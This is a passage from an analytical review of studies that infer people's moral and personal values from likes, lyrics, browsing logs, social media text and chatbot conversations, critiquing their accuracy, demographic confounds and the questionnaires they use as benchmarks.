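If values show more clearly in words, the content of what people like might reveal more than its name. *More than Words* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2022) tested this with song lyrics. Its data came from LikeYouth, a Facebook research app that reached about 64,000 people, mostly in Italy. Of these, 3,920 correctly completed the moral foundations questionnaire, and 1,386 of them had liked at least ten pages about musicians.

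For each liked artist, the researchers took the five most popular songs on a lyrics website and kept those in English, which left 15,895 songs. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, scored each song on four themes: romance, obscenity, world and life, and death and violence. The researchers also used word lists to score each song for positive or negative feeling, for eight emotions such as joy and fear, and for how strongly its words evoke each moral foundation. They averaged all these scores over each person's liked artists and fitted a random forest to predict people's questionnaire answers from the averages.

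The best correlations were 0.27 for authority, 0.26 for purity and 0.20 for loyalty, and 0.30 for the three combined. Those for care and fairness were only 0.12 and 0.08. Even the best result explains only 9% of the variance, though the model used no site names or political pages. Much of the predictive power came from emotional tone. Positive and negative feeling alone gave correlations of 0.19 for both authority and purity.

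The design assumes that people who like an artist's page also like that artist's most popular songs, and that the English lyrics matter to listeners who are mostly Italian. Some of the signal may come from genre. Death metal and pop ballads have different audiences as well as different lyrics, so a lyrics score can indicate who listens to the music even if those listeners don't understand the words.

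### Value, or politics, religion and age?

Kalimeri and colleagues combined the five foundations into two groups, individualising (care and fairness) and binding (loyalty, authority and purity), and fitted a model to predict which group a person leaned towards. At least five of the ten most useful desktop sites for this prediction were partisan news or opinion outlets. Fox News, The Blaze and CNS News predicted a leaning towards binding, and Daily Kos predicted one towards individualising. On phones, the Huffington Post predicted individualising, while Fox News, a Bible app and the religious-text app Gospel Library predicted binding.

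A model with these predictors mostly detects politics and religion, and it may add nothing to what researchers would learn by asking people about their party and church attendance.

Deleting news sites such as Fox News from the data would not solve this, because a model could still infer people's politics from their hobbies and interests. In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022) studied about 91,000 users of the discussion site Reddit who had labelled themselves with their results from a political test. Using only activity in non-political forums, the best of several models predicted users' economic ideology with 90.63% accuracy and their social ideology with 83.09%. These figures are not comparable with AUROC scores, because accuracy depends on how evenly the sample divides.

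Religion has a similar effect in personality research. Slides by the psychologist David Stillwell (2018) list Christianity, the Book of Mormon and a Christian charity among the Likes that distinguish highly agreeable people, and atheism and Friedrich Nietzsche among those that distinguish disagreeable people. Because agreeableness and benevolence are closely linked, a researcher might use the same Likes in a model to estimate benevolence, but the model would then tend to score kind atheists too low and unkind churchgoers too high.

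*Modelling Moral Traits with Music Listening Preferences and Demographics* (Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis, 2021) predicted the moral foundations of 1,062 Canadians from their ratings of 13 music genres. AUROC ranged from 0.56 for fairness to 0.69 for purity, and Christian music was the most useful genre for prediction. Liking Christian music correlated with purity scores at 0.38, and an AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. This one rating, which is close to a question about religion, therefore predicted purity nearly as well as all 13 genres together.

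Some of the predictors of basic values also reflect age. Using Snapchat, which Kalimeri and colleagues note is very popular with people aged 18 to 24, was the strongest predictor of low conservation and of high openness to change. Visiting the website of AARP, an American organisation for older people, predicted higher scores for security and lower scores for power.

Some of these clues are more than proxies. Tradition includes respect for religious customs, and someone who opens a Bible app every morning is following one, which is about as direct as behavioural evidence gets. Snapchat use is only a proxy, because sending disappearing photos doesn't conflict with valuing tradition. It predicts low conservation mainly because of who uses the app, so a devout 20-year-old who messages her friends there gets the wrong score.

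The results are consistent with the proxy explanation but don't prove it. In the American, Italian and Canadian data, the best predictions were for authority and purity, and fairness was always among the worst. Since American liberals and conservatives differ most on the binding foundations, a model that detected only politics would produce this pattern in the American data. But the model could instead be detecting the values themselves, because people who value loyalty and authority may express those values by joining visible groups with their own media, music and apps, while no particular website obviously attracts people who value fairness.

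### Testing for gain over demographics

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations directly by fitting a model to age, gender, education, party and religion alone, then adding the digital traces and measuring how much better it predicts the values of people not used to fit it. Only the improvement would reflect information about values that the demographics don't contain.

Kalimeri and colleagues could have run most of this test, because they recorded everyone's age, gender, education, income and political party, but not their religion. However, they report only models fitted to digital traces. The two music studies come closer, though they start with music and add demographics, which is the reverse of what the test requires.

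In the lyrics study, adding age and gender hardly changed the results. For the binding foundations, the correlation went from 0.28 to 0.27. Preniqi and colleagues conclude that musical taste captures moral values in a way that goes far beyond basic demographics. But if the lyrics already indicate roughly how old someone is, adding age will change little, even if lyrics predict values only because they reflect age. A further problem is that almost half of the 3,920 people who completed the questionnaire had not given their age, so the researchers estimated it from their Likes. When they reran the models on people who had stated their age, predictions were about as accurate for the binding foundations and slightly less accurate for care and fairness. This check removes the estimated ages, but it still adds age to a model that already includes the lyrics.

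They also used SHAP values, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, and found that demographics received only a small share. But when two inputs carry the same information, the method can split the credit between them or give most of it to one, so a small share for age doesn't show how well age alone would have predicted the outcome.

In the Canadian study, adding age and gender to the genre ratings raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.67 for loyalty and from 0.57 to 0.62 for care. For loyalty, this more than doubled the variance explained, from about 6% to about 14%, though that estimate is rough because the scores varied between test groups. Preniqi and colleagues call the overall improvement minimal. Adding education and party as well raised most scores by at most another 0.02, with a larger rise for fairness.

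How much the missing test matters depends on how far traces and demographics overlap. Suppose a prediction from traces correlates with the questionnaire at *r*, a prediction from demographics also correlates with it at *r*, and the two predictions correlate with each other at *c*. The best linear combination of them then explains a share of the variance equal to

2*r*² / (1 + *c*).

Kalimeri and colleagues' model for binding against individualising had an AUROC of 0.66, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.35, or 12% of the variance. If demographics predicted equally well and overlapped little with the traces (*c* = 0.3), the two together would explain 19%, so a month of browsing logs would have added seven percentage points to what a few survey questions provided. If *c* were 0.7, they would explain 14%, and the logs would have added two points. The published score is compatible with both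 values of *c*.

This difference matters in practice for a system meant to act on someone's behalf. Most people can state their age, party and religion in under a minute, so collecting a log that reveals only those facts sacrifices a lot of privacy for little benefit. Such a log also misrepresents people whose values are unusual for their group, who most need the system to treat them as individuals. For example, a retired man might read Fox News, use a Bible app and care more about refugees and the climate than about anything else. Every strong clue in his log would wrongly suggest that he scores low on universalism, and a system that relied on those clues would choose his charities as if he were the average member of his church.

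## Words in public posts and in conversations with chatbots

A browsing log that lists only website names leaves out what people wrote on those sites. If people often express their values in words, as Kalimeri and colleagues suspected, their writing should contain evidence of those values that isn't in the log.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, looked for those clues on Reddit. They publicly invited people to take a survey, with a prize draw for $100 gift cards. They kept the 799 people who answered carefully and had written at least 100 posts or comments. About two thirds were men, and half were in their twenties. Each person completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, and the researchers downloaded up to 1,000 of their latest posts and comments, an average of about 20,000 words each.

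Most of the ten values had only two questions each, and for some values people's answers to the two were weakly correlated. Chen and colleagues therefore combined nine of the values into four broader scores (self-transcendence, self-enhancement, conservation, and openness to change) and kept hedonism as a fifth.

The researchers scored the posts with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work, anxiety and swearing. A person's score for a category is the percentage of their words that belong to it. Someone who wrote 20,000 words, 60 of them about family, scores 0.3% for family.

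The largest correlations, about 0.18 each, were all with self-transcendence. People who scored high on it used more joining words such as "and", "with" and "we", more words about health, and more words expressing worry. People who scored high on hedonism used more swear words (0.16) and fewer words about work (−0.16), while those who scored high on openness to change used fewer words about family (−0.16). No single word category explained more than about 3% of the variance in any value.

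Chen and colleagues suggest that people high in self-transcendence give more advice, and that giving advice involves mentioning other people, dwelling on what could go wrong and writing longer sentences. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the correlations might disappear on a site where nobody asks for advice. Age could also explain some of them. A 45-year-old parent has more reason than a student to write about family and health, and the published correlations weren't adjusted for age.

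### Why the regression looked better than the classifiers

The paper reports two sets of results from the same people and words. Linear regressions on the word categories explained between 14% and 18% of the variance in the five values. Classifiers that sorted people into a high and a low half on each value had an AUROC of 0.56 for self-enhancement, 0.59 for conservation, 0.60 for self-transcendence, and 0.61 for both openness to change and hedonism. These AUROCs correspond to between 2% and 6% of the variance under the conversion given earlier.

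The classifiers had a rotating held-out test with ten groups. The paper mentions no such test for the regressions, so they were probably scored on the same people they were fitted to. Such a score includes whatever fits by chance. If *k* categories have no relation to a value at all, a regression on *n* people will still explain, on average,

*k* / (*n* − 1)

of the variance. Chen and colleagues had about 50 categories and 799 people, so noise alone would produce an *R*² of about 6%.

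The overfitting then reduces accuracy a second time, when researchers apply the model to new people. For self-transcendence, the regression explained 17.0% of the variance. If all 50 or so categories entered the model, the standard correction for chance fit lowers this to about 11.5%, which is what the ideal weights would explain. The estimated weights would explain only about 5% in new people, because they partly reflect chance patterns in this sample. The same calculation for all five values gives 2% to 7%, close to what the AUROC scores imply.

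Chen and colleagues call the classifiers' advantage over guessing "real but small", but even that slightly overstates it, because they tried many classifiers and reported the best one for each value. Twenty thousand words of a person's writing therefore predicted their values about as well as a month of website names did in Kalimeri and colleagues' study.

Chen and colleagues propose using this small advantage to find volunteers by ranking users on predicted self-transcendence. With an AUROC of 0.60, about 65% of the people in the top tenth of such a ranking would be above average, compared with 50% of people picked at random. That would help a charity choose whom to invite, but about a third of the people it identified as caring would be below average.

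### Later classifiers

Maheshwari, Reganti and colleagues (2017), in *A Societal Sentiment Analysis*, collected text and questionnaire answers from 367 Twitter users, 60 Facebook users and 767 people who wrote an essay about the values that guide their lives. The groups counted as holding or not holding a value were uneven because the researchers didn't split the scores at the median. For example, 98% of the Facebook users counted as valuing security.

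Their models based on word categories were right for 56% to 66% of people, depending on the value, after the researchers had picked the most useful categories for each value. Some of these results are essentially no better than giving everyone the same answer, even when the comparison uses the essay writers, who were the most evenly split of the three groups. For achievement, the model was right 65.8% of the time, and answering "yes" for every essay writer would have been right 65.7% of the time. For universalism, the model did better than a constant answer by about 12 percentage points.

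Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, tried to extract more information from a smaller dataset. They recruited 125 students in Singapore who completed Schwartz's 56-item survey and shared their Facebook archives, which held 383,335 posts after the students removed any they considered sensitive. Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese dialects, Malay and Indian languages, so an American dictionary misses some of their vocabulary. The researchers added Singlish words that occur in similar contexts to words already in the dictionary. For example, "chim", which means difficult, could go in the same category as "difficult".

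They also used the correlations that Schwartz's circle predicts among values. Among these students, for example, conservation and openness to change correlated at −0.65. The first layer of their model predicts each value separately, and the second adjusts each prediction using the others. This can cancel out some noise, but it draws on the same posts, so it can't recover anything about a person that the posts don't contain.

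Silva and colleagues report a considerable improvement over earlier methods, but with a sample of 125, an accuracy of 60% could easily be nine points too high or too low. They then applied the model to 85,308 Twitter users in Singapore and found that the predicted values were related to each other in the way Schwartz's theory describes. This is weak support because they had built those relations into the model.

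### The values in a text and the values of its writer

All these classifiers learned from the writers' questionnaire answers, so they could use clues that mean nothing to a reader, such as how often someone writes "and". Other researchers ask which values a reader would see expressed in a text.

The values a text expresses can differ from the values its writer holds. A charity copywriter may write about compassion because it is her job, while a man who looks after his disabled brother posts only about football. A program that correctly labelled the values expressed in their posts would still wrongly rank the copywriter as the more benevolent of the two.

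Language models can now do this labelling with little human effort, and *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the models do it. The researchers collected posts from the feeds of 281 users of X, formerly Twitter, and had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 of them. After a short training session and a test that screened out people who had not understood the task, each rater scored 30 posts on all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6.

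The raters often disagreed. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it and nobody saw tradition, but they were divided over whether it expressed humility. The table shows how closely one person's ranking of the 19 values in a post matched various alternatives, averaged over posts.

| Compared with one reader's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
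| Another reader | 0.20 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, a language model, as supplied | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o after training on posts that readers agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.33 |

Epstein and colleagues point out that these correlations understate the agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each see a different faint value in a post, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers. The untrained model agreed with readers less than they agreed with each other, but after training it agreed with them more than they did with each other.

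Part of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict how much of it they saw in other people's posts. That is why it helped to adjust the model to each reader, which the researchers did with a random forest that used the reader's answers to 25 extra questions about how strongly a given post reflects a given value.

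The best model in this study therefore predicts which values a particular reader will see in a post. This suits Epstein and colleagues' purposes, which include choosing posts for people's feeds, but the study didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they valued.

Researchers have nevertheless added up such labels to describe people and communities. Epstein and colleagues describe one project that built value profiles for 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments, and another that found a strong stance against conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy. The forum result makes sense, but it may reflect what people argue for there more than how they live. For example, a vegan who argues against convention in the forum may still follow all the rules at work.

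Language models also make some mistakes more often than others. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked for the main value in each. The models' first answer was correct 68% of the time (86% for the best model), and the correct value was among their top three 89% of the time.

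The texts were easier to label than ordinary writing. The researchers kept only texts that two other AI systems had labelled identically, about a third of those given to both, and then chose the clearest. Even so, two people who independently chose the main value of each text agreed only 62% of the time.

In half of their errors, the models chose a value next to the correct one in the circle, and several of these confusions ran mostly in one direction. The models labelled 30% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 3% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They labelled 14% of the tradition texts as conformity, but only 2% of the conformity texts as tradition. Overall, they labelled 6.7% of the texts as tradition, when the correct share was 10%.

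Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a system combines evidence from thousands of a person's messages, but mistakes in the same direction accumulate. If a model keeps classifying a family's religious customs as obedience to rules, a longer record will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

### A month of casual conversation

People tell chatbots about their jobs, families and worries, often at length, so these conversations are a richer source than likes or site names. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with a chatbot called Day. The participants came from the researchers' personal and professional networks and described 15 cultural identities between them. On average, each participant sent 159 messages over 8.5 sessions.

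Day ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a good friend and bring up new topics, and didn't mention values. Participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three questions for each of the 19 values. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's conversations and predicted how that person would answer each question, giving a rating from 1 to 6, its confidence and its evidence.

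Unlike Chen and colleagues' classifiers, Gemini had no questionnaire answers to learn from, so it had to infer people's values from what they expressed, as a friend would.

The model's rating matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, because always answering 4 on a six-point scale would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5, half the scale.

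Weighted kappa is a fairer measure. It is 0 when agreement is no better than expected by chance, given how often each side uses each rating, and 1 when agreement is perfect. It penalises large misses more than small ones. The table lists all 19 values from highest kappa to lowest. "Face" means protecting one's public image.

| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
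| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Conformity (not upsetting people) | 30% | 57% | 0.37 |
| Stimulation | 35% | 62% | 0.37 |
| Universalism (equality and justice) | 27% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 48% | 76% | 0.33 |
| Hedonism | 27% | 65% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction (action) | 43% | 73% | 0.32 |
| Security (personal) | 24% | 59% | 0.31 |
| Universalism (nature) | 37% | 70% | 0.26 |
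| Benevolence (dependability) | 38% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Power (over people) | 24% | 56% | 0.23 |
| Universalism (tolerance) | 32% | 76% | 0.19 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Conformity (rules) | 14% | 57% | 0.12 |
| Power (wealth) | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security (of society) | 21% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |

For independent thinking, in the last row, the model was within one point in three quarters of cases, but its kappa was almost zero. This closeness is misleading because nearly everyone in such a group says that forming their own opinions matters to them, so a high rating is usually about right but doesn't show who values it more. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the low kappa, since participants' answers to its three questions on independent thinking were barely consistent with each other.

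Across whole values, the model's profiles correlated with the questionnaires at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. A model can raise this kind of correlation just by predicting the values that most people put first. The Reddit users, for example, rated self-transcendence well above their own average and conservation well below it, and a program could reproduce that order without reading anything they wrote. An informative test would compare the model with a program that gives every participant the group's average answers.

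The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data, which would fit the neglect of tradition that Chetvergov and colleagues found in other models. But the conversations may also have contributed. Only 6% of the topics were about culture, compared with 23% about people and 22% about lifestyle. Someone who keeps their grandparents' customs may never mention them to a chatbot.

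The model often treated such silence as evidence that a person cared little about a subject. One participant rated the importance of his country's stability 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model again gave it 2, though he had talked about meditation and thought the connection obvious. The model also drew too much from small details. One man rated his interest in wealth 5, but the model rated it 2, citing a cheap kebab he had enjoyed for lunch.

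### Have language models raised the scores?

We can't tell from Yun and colleagues' figures whether language models predict self-reported values better than word counts did. They were studying how people experience such inferences, and they report agreement between ratings rather than AUROC. Their sample of 20 people is also too small, because at that size a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.16 and 0.66.

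The comparison needs many more people. If word counts reached an AUROC of 0.60 and a language model reached 0.67, a researcher would need nearly 600 people in each of two separate groups to detect the difference reliably. Testing both methods on the same people's writing would require fewer participants and ensure that neither method was tested on a more talkative group.

### Why being convinced is not accuracy

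After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This was their opinion of AI in general, and some may have held it before the study. Only five of the 20 preferred the model's chart of their values when they compared it with their questionnaire chart without knowing which was which. So at least eight of the 13 who agreed had judged that their own questionnaire answers described them better.

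Explanations can also persuade people of things that are false. The model justified each rating in the first person, as if the participant were speaking, and drew on things they had really said. The man it had rated 2 for concern about his country's stability read its reasoning and began to agree: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." His agreement with the model went up, although his conversations and questionnaire answer had not changed.

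Two other participants changed their minds for a better reason: the model's explanations made them realise they had misread some of the questions. One of them said she would now answer as the model had. An interviewer who hears only "yes, that's me" can't tell whether a participant has corrected a mistake or merely been persuaded. Researchers could test this by attaching equally fluent explanations to ratings they had deliberately changed, and counting how many people accept those ratings. Yun and colleagues recognise the problem, and treat participants' judgements as evidence of how the system comes across, not of how accurate it is.

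A blind test in the same study gives stronger evidence. For each of five questions, participants read four answers that AI had written in their name and rated from 1 to 6 how much each sounded like them. One answer drew on their conversations, another on their 19 questionnaire scores, a third on random values, and the fourth on values opposite to theirs. On questions that participants had written themselves, such as one they would ask a potential friend, the four types of answer scored 4.83, 4.62, 3.70 and 2.27, in that order.

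The model had clearly learned something about each person. But "sounds like me" covers style as well as values, and participants commented on style more than on anything else. A question about wealth and the duties of the rich was closer to a test of values. On that question, answers based on the twenty-minute questionnaire scored about the same (4.85) as answers based on three hours of conversation over a month (4.80).

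### One person, several audiences

People tell a chatbot that poses as a friend what they would tell a friend. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, September 2026) examined how much the values people express depend on whom they are writing to. Eighteen people, most of them students, uploaded 79 chat histories, each with a different person or group, from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. A language model rated every conversation on each of Schwartz's ten values, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5 (a strong expression of it).

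The model could also answer "no data". In early trials without this option, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up, the same mistake Yun and colleagues' participants noticed. Koo and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each relationship, giving more weight to conversations that revealed more.

To test whether relationships differed, the researchers built a profile of each one from 70% of its conversations, then used the profiles to guess which relationship the remaining conversations came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing the results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value with one contact than with another. When they picked one of the two contacts, their answer matched the model's 71% of the time. The researchers had chosen the largest differences the model found for each person, so agreement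 on smaller ones would probably be lower.

The audience is only part of the explanation, because relationships also differ in their subjects and roles. One man's achievement score was high in a group for finishing video games as fast as possible, where achievement is the topic. Another man scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. In one close friendship, teasing was a sign of affection, and the participant associated a rise in the benevolence score with the two friends becoming more formal with each other.

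Koo and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically treat the values people express as a noisy measure of the values they hold. One participant said that achievement mattered far more to them than their chats suggested. Averaging over more messages gives a better estimate of a person's real values if the only error is random noise. But if the person also expresses different values to different audiences, the average will reflect who they write to most, however many messages are collected.

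Suppose a woman's messages score 4.5 for achievement when she writes to colleagues and 3.0 when she writes to friends. If 80% of her messages go to colleagues, her average is 4.2. If she goes on leave and the shares reverse, it drops to 3.3, although her values have not changed. A system that relied on the average would rate her as less ambitious and might stop showing her job openings.

One participant in Koo and colleagues' study suggested a better way to read the profiles. She took the values that varied between her relationships as describing how she treats different people, and the values that stayed the same as describing herself. A chatbot that has only its own conversations with her can't make that comparison, because those conversations all have the same audience.

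## Whether value questionnaires are a sound yardstick

Most of the scores so far compare a model's prediction with a questionnaire. A low score can mean that digital traces contain little about a person's values, that the questionnaire measures those values poorly, or that the two measure different things. Which explanation is right matters because some AI developers already use questionnaires as the target. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used 959 Americans' scores on 19 values, measured with Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, as profiles of the users a language model should suit. Any errors in the questionnaire scores carry over to such a system.

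Kalimeri and colleagues predicted gender with an AUROC of up to 0.90 from the same logs that gave weak results for values, so neither the data nor the method was useless. But people know their gender and report it the same way each time. Their answers about values are less consistent, and this inconsistency alone would lower a model's score.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

Reliability is how far a measure agrees with itself, from 0 to 1. It estimates the share of the differences in people's scores that is real, with the rest being noise. Researchers can give the same questionnaire twice, or check whether the questions about one value agree with each other. The usual statistic for the second method is Cronbach's alpha. For a value with two questions whose answers correlate at *r*, it is essentially

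alpha = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

In Chen and colleagues' Reddit study, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.78. An alpha of 0.27 on two questions means the answers correlated at only about 0.16. Kalimeri and colleagues' alphas were higher, ranging from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement, and from 0.73 to 0.82 for the moral foundations.

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(first reliability × second reliability).

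Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.80. The square root of their product is 0.69, so the researcher observes a correlation of about 0.28. A relation that really explains 16% of the variance appears to explain 8%. The formula holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

The same formula gives the highest score a model could reach. A model that predicted exactly how much everyone valued tradition would correlate with Kalimeri and colleagues' questionnaire at √0.60, or 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. Across all ten values, the average reliability was 0.76, which puts the ceiling at an AUROC of about 0.92. The best AUROCs actually achieved averaged 0.59, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.20. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire raises that correlation to only 0.23.

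The pattern across values also counts against noise as the main cause. If it were, the models should have done worst on the least reliable scales, but benevolence (reliability 0.81) was harder to predict than tradition (0.60).

Questionnaire noise matters more in the Reddit study. After Chen and colleagues merged the values into broader scores, the reliabilities were all above 0.50. Their AUROC of 0.60 for self-transcendence corresponds to a correlation of 0.22, which could be as high as 0.31 after correcting for noise. The words would then explain at most only about 10% of the variance in self-transcendence, compared with about 5% before correction.

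These corrections are rough because alpha isn't quite the same as reliability. Schwartz defends low alphas by arguing that some questions are meant to cover different parts of a value. Universalism, for example, includes concern for people everywhere and for nature, and someone may care steadily about the first but not the second. Their answers would disagree without being noisy, so the correction would be too large. Alpha also misses any error that affects every answer in the same way, such as when a man overrates his kindness on all the questions about benevolence.

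Value ratings inferred from digital traces are noisy too. When Koo and colleagues had 12 language models rate values in the same 245 conversations, the models' ratings differed by an average of 0.84 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Correcting for this noise would estimate how much a better rater could learn from the conversations. But a program has to act on the rating it has, so an evaluation of that program should correct only for noise in the questionnaire.

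### Values in people's own words

A consistent questionnaire may still leave out what matters most to a person. *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) compared an older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, with people's own accounts of their values. The 767 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed three exercises in random order. They wrote for at least six minutes about their most important values, wrote for another six about everything they had done in the past seven days, and rated the survey's 57 items as guiding principles in their lives.

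The researchers used software to find themes, which were sets of words that tended to occur in the same essays. The values essays yielded 16 themes, including work, honesty and empathy, and the behaviour essays yielded 27, including chores, gaming and pet care. The researchers then scored each person on each theme by counting words, as in the Reddit study.

The values essays agreed with the survey much less than two measures of the same thing should. People who used more religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, and those who used more words about honesty scored higher on benevolence, but the correlations were mostly small. Boyd and colleagues illustrate the gap with a participant who wrote about keeping a moral standing with everyone, earning money honestly and staying positive. They argue that this person's survey scores show no strong or coherent values. This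 seems too harsh, because the score for power was 1.72 points below the person's average, by far the lowest of the ten values. Someone who cares about honest work and good relations with everyone may well have little interest in power.

The main test counted how many of the 27 behaviour themes each measure could predict, including only correlations that explained at least 1% of the variance. The ten survey scores predicted 6 behaviour themes, and the 16 themes from the values essays predicted 14. The survey predicted only two behaviour themes that the essays did not, relaxation and meetings.

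Boyd and colleagues then analysed Facebook status updates from 130,828 people who had each written at least 200 words. Nobody had asked these people to describe their values, so the researchers searched the updates for the value words they had found in the essays. They also extracted 30 new themes from the updates to represent behaviour and everyday thoughts. For the 1,260 users who had taken the survey, survey scores agreed with the value words even less than in the first study. The survey scores also had few links to the new themes, while the value words had many. Boyd and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are "inadequate for painting an accurate picture of individual mental life".

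Part of the essays' advantage probably comes from measuring both values and behaviour from writing. The word "child" belongs to both a value theme about family and a behaviour theme about family care, and "money" and "spend" belong to both indulgence and financial concerns. A mother who mentions her child in both essays strengthens the correlation, even if she does so only because she has a child. The paper doesn't mention removing shared words in the first study. The researchers did remove them in the Facebook study, but "God" could still count as a value and "Lord" as behaviour in the same post. Some of the Facebook themes, such as severe weather, are things people post about rather than do.

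The essays also had more chances to predict behaviour, because they supplied 16 themes and the survey only ten scales. Suppose each essay theme and survey scale had the same independent chance of predicting a given behaviour theme. If ten predictors predict 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, 16 would predict about 9. Having more predictors could therefore explain about three of the eight extra behaviour themes that the essays predicted.

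Although the threshold is low, chance would account for only about two of the 14 themes and one or two of the 6. Explaining 1% of the variance requires a correlation of only 0.10, but among 767 people a correlation that large arises by chance about once in 180 comparisons. The bigger problem is that a measure can pass the threshold for many kinds of behaviour without predicting any of them well.

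Boyd and colleagues had the data for a better test, but their paper doesn't report it. Participants also answered fixed questions about their recent behaviour, and these answers agreed closely with the behaviour essays. If the values essays had predicted the fixed answers better than the survey did, shared wording could hardly have explained the difference.

The themes may also have differed from the survey results because they were drawn from the essays rather than from Schwartz's theory. Ponizovskiy, Ardag, Boyd and colleagues built a dictionary of words that refer to Schwartz's ten values. Its scores for seven of the ten correlated with people's self-reports at between 0.1 and 0.4. Even when the words are chosen to fit the theory, people's writing matches their questionnaire answers only modestly.

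### How well stated values predict conduct

Nobody observed any behaviour in Boyd and colleagues' study. Research on moral identity comes closer to real conduct. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which is about 5% of the variance. The behaviour included helping people, refraining from harm and following the ethical code of an organisation. The correlation varied with the source of the information about it:

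| Measure of behaviour | Correlation with moral identity |
|---|---|
| People's reports of their own past behaviour | 0.25 |
| Reports by other people | 0.25 |
| What people said they would do | 0.19 |
| Behaviour that researchers observed or recorded | 0.17 |

These differences were only marginally significant. Reports by other people did not show a much weaker link than people's own reports, as they should have if self-flattery were the main source of the link. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that moral identity predicts general behaviour better than behaviour in one narrow situation. A colleague's report may cover months of behaviour, while an experiment often records a single choice.

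Measures that are harder to fake did no better than questionnaires. Some researchers time how quickly people pair words such as "me" and "honest", and others remind people of their moral identity and see whether they then behave differently. These studies averaged a correlation of 0.11. Most used reminders, so they provide little evidence about the timed tests, but they give no reason to think that questionnaires are the problem.

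Attitudes, which are usually more specific than basic values, predict behaviour better. Kraus pooled 88 studies in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and what they later did. The link was stronger for attitudes that people were certain of or had formed through direct experience.

van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, tested in three Dutch samples whether general values are simply too general. Among 2,320 people, scores for care and fairness did not significantly predict voluntary work or the hours people spent looking after someone. Among 1,396 people in the first Covid lockdown, four moral values together added between 1.3% and 2.7% to the variance that age, gender and education explained in following the rules.

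In the third sample, of 2,379 people, general concern for care and fairness had almost no relation to eating meat substitutes. Adding more specific questions, about care and fairness towards animals, raised the variance explained from 5.2% to 9.9%, but these questions hardly predicted how often people ate chicken. All the behaviour was self-reported, and the scales were short, with reliabilities as low as 0.49 in the lockdown study. Noise therefore accounts for some of the weak prediction in that study, but the care and fairness scale predicted almost nothing in the other two samples despite a reliability of 0.88.

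Some values show in behaviour more than others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong links to behaviour for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggest social pressure may explain the difference. Most people help a friend who is moving house, some because they rank benevolence first and others because the friend expects it, so helping doesn't show who ranks benevolence first. This could be one reason benevolence was so hard to predict from browsing, even though people answered the questions about it consistently.

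Values also seem to be more closely related to behaviour in people who hold them strongly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the correlation between a value and self-reported everyday behaviour was higher among people who rated the value as very important. This was true even for behaviour that circumstances limit, such as the share of spending that went on clothes and shoes. A median split hides this pattern because it puts a committed environmentalist in the same High group as someone who cares slightly more than average.

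### Flattery, missing occasions and many acts

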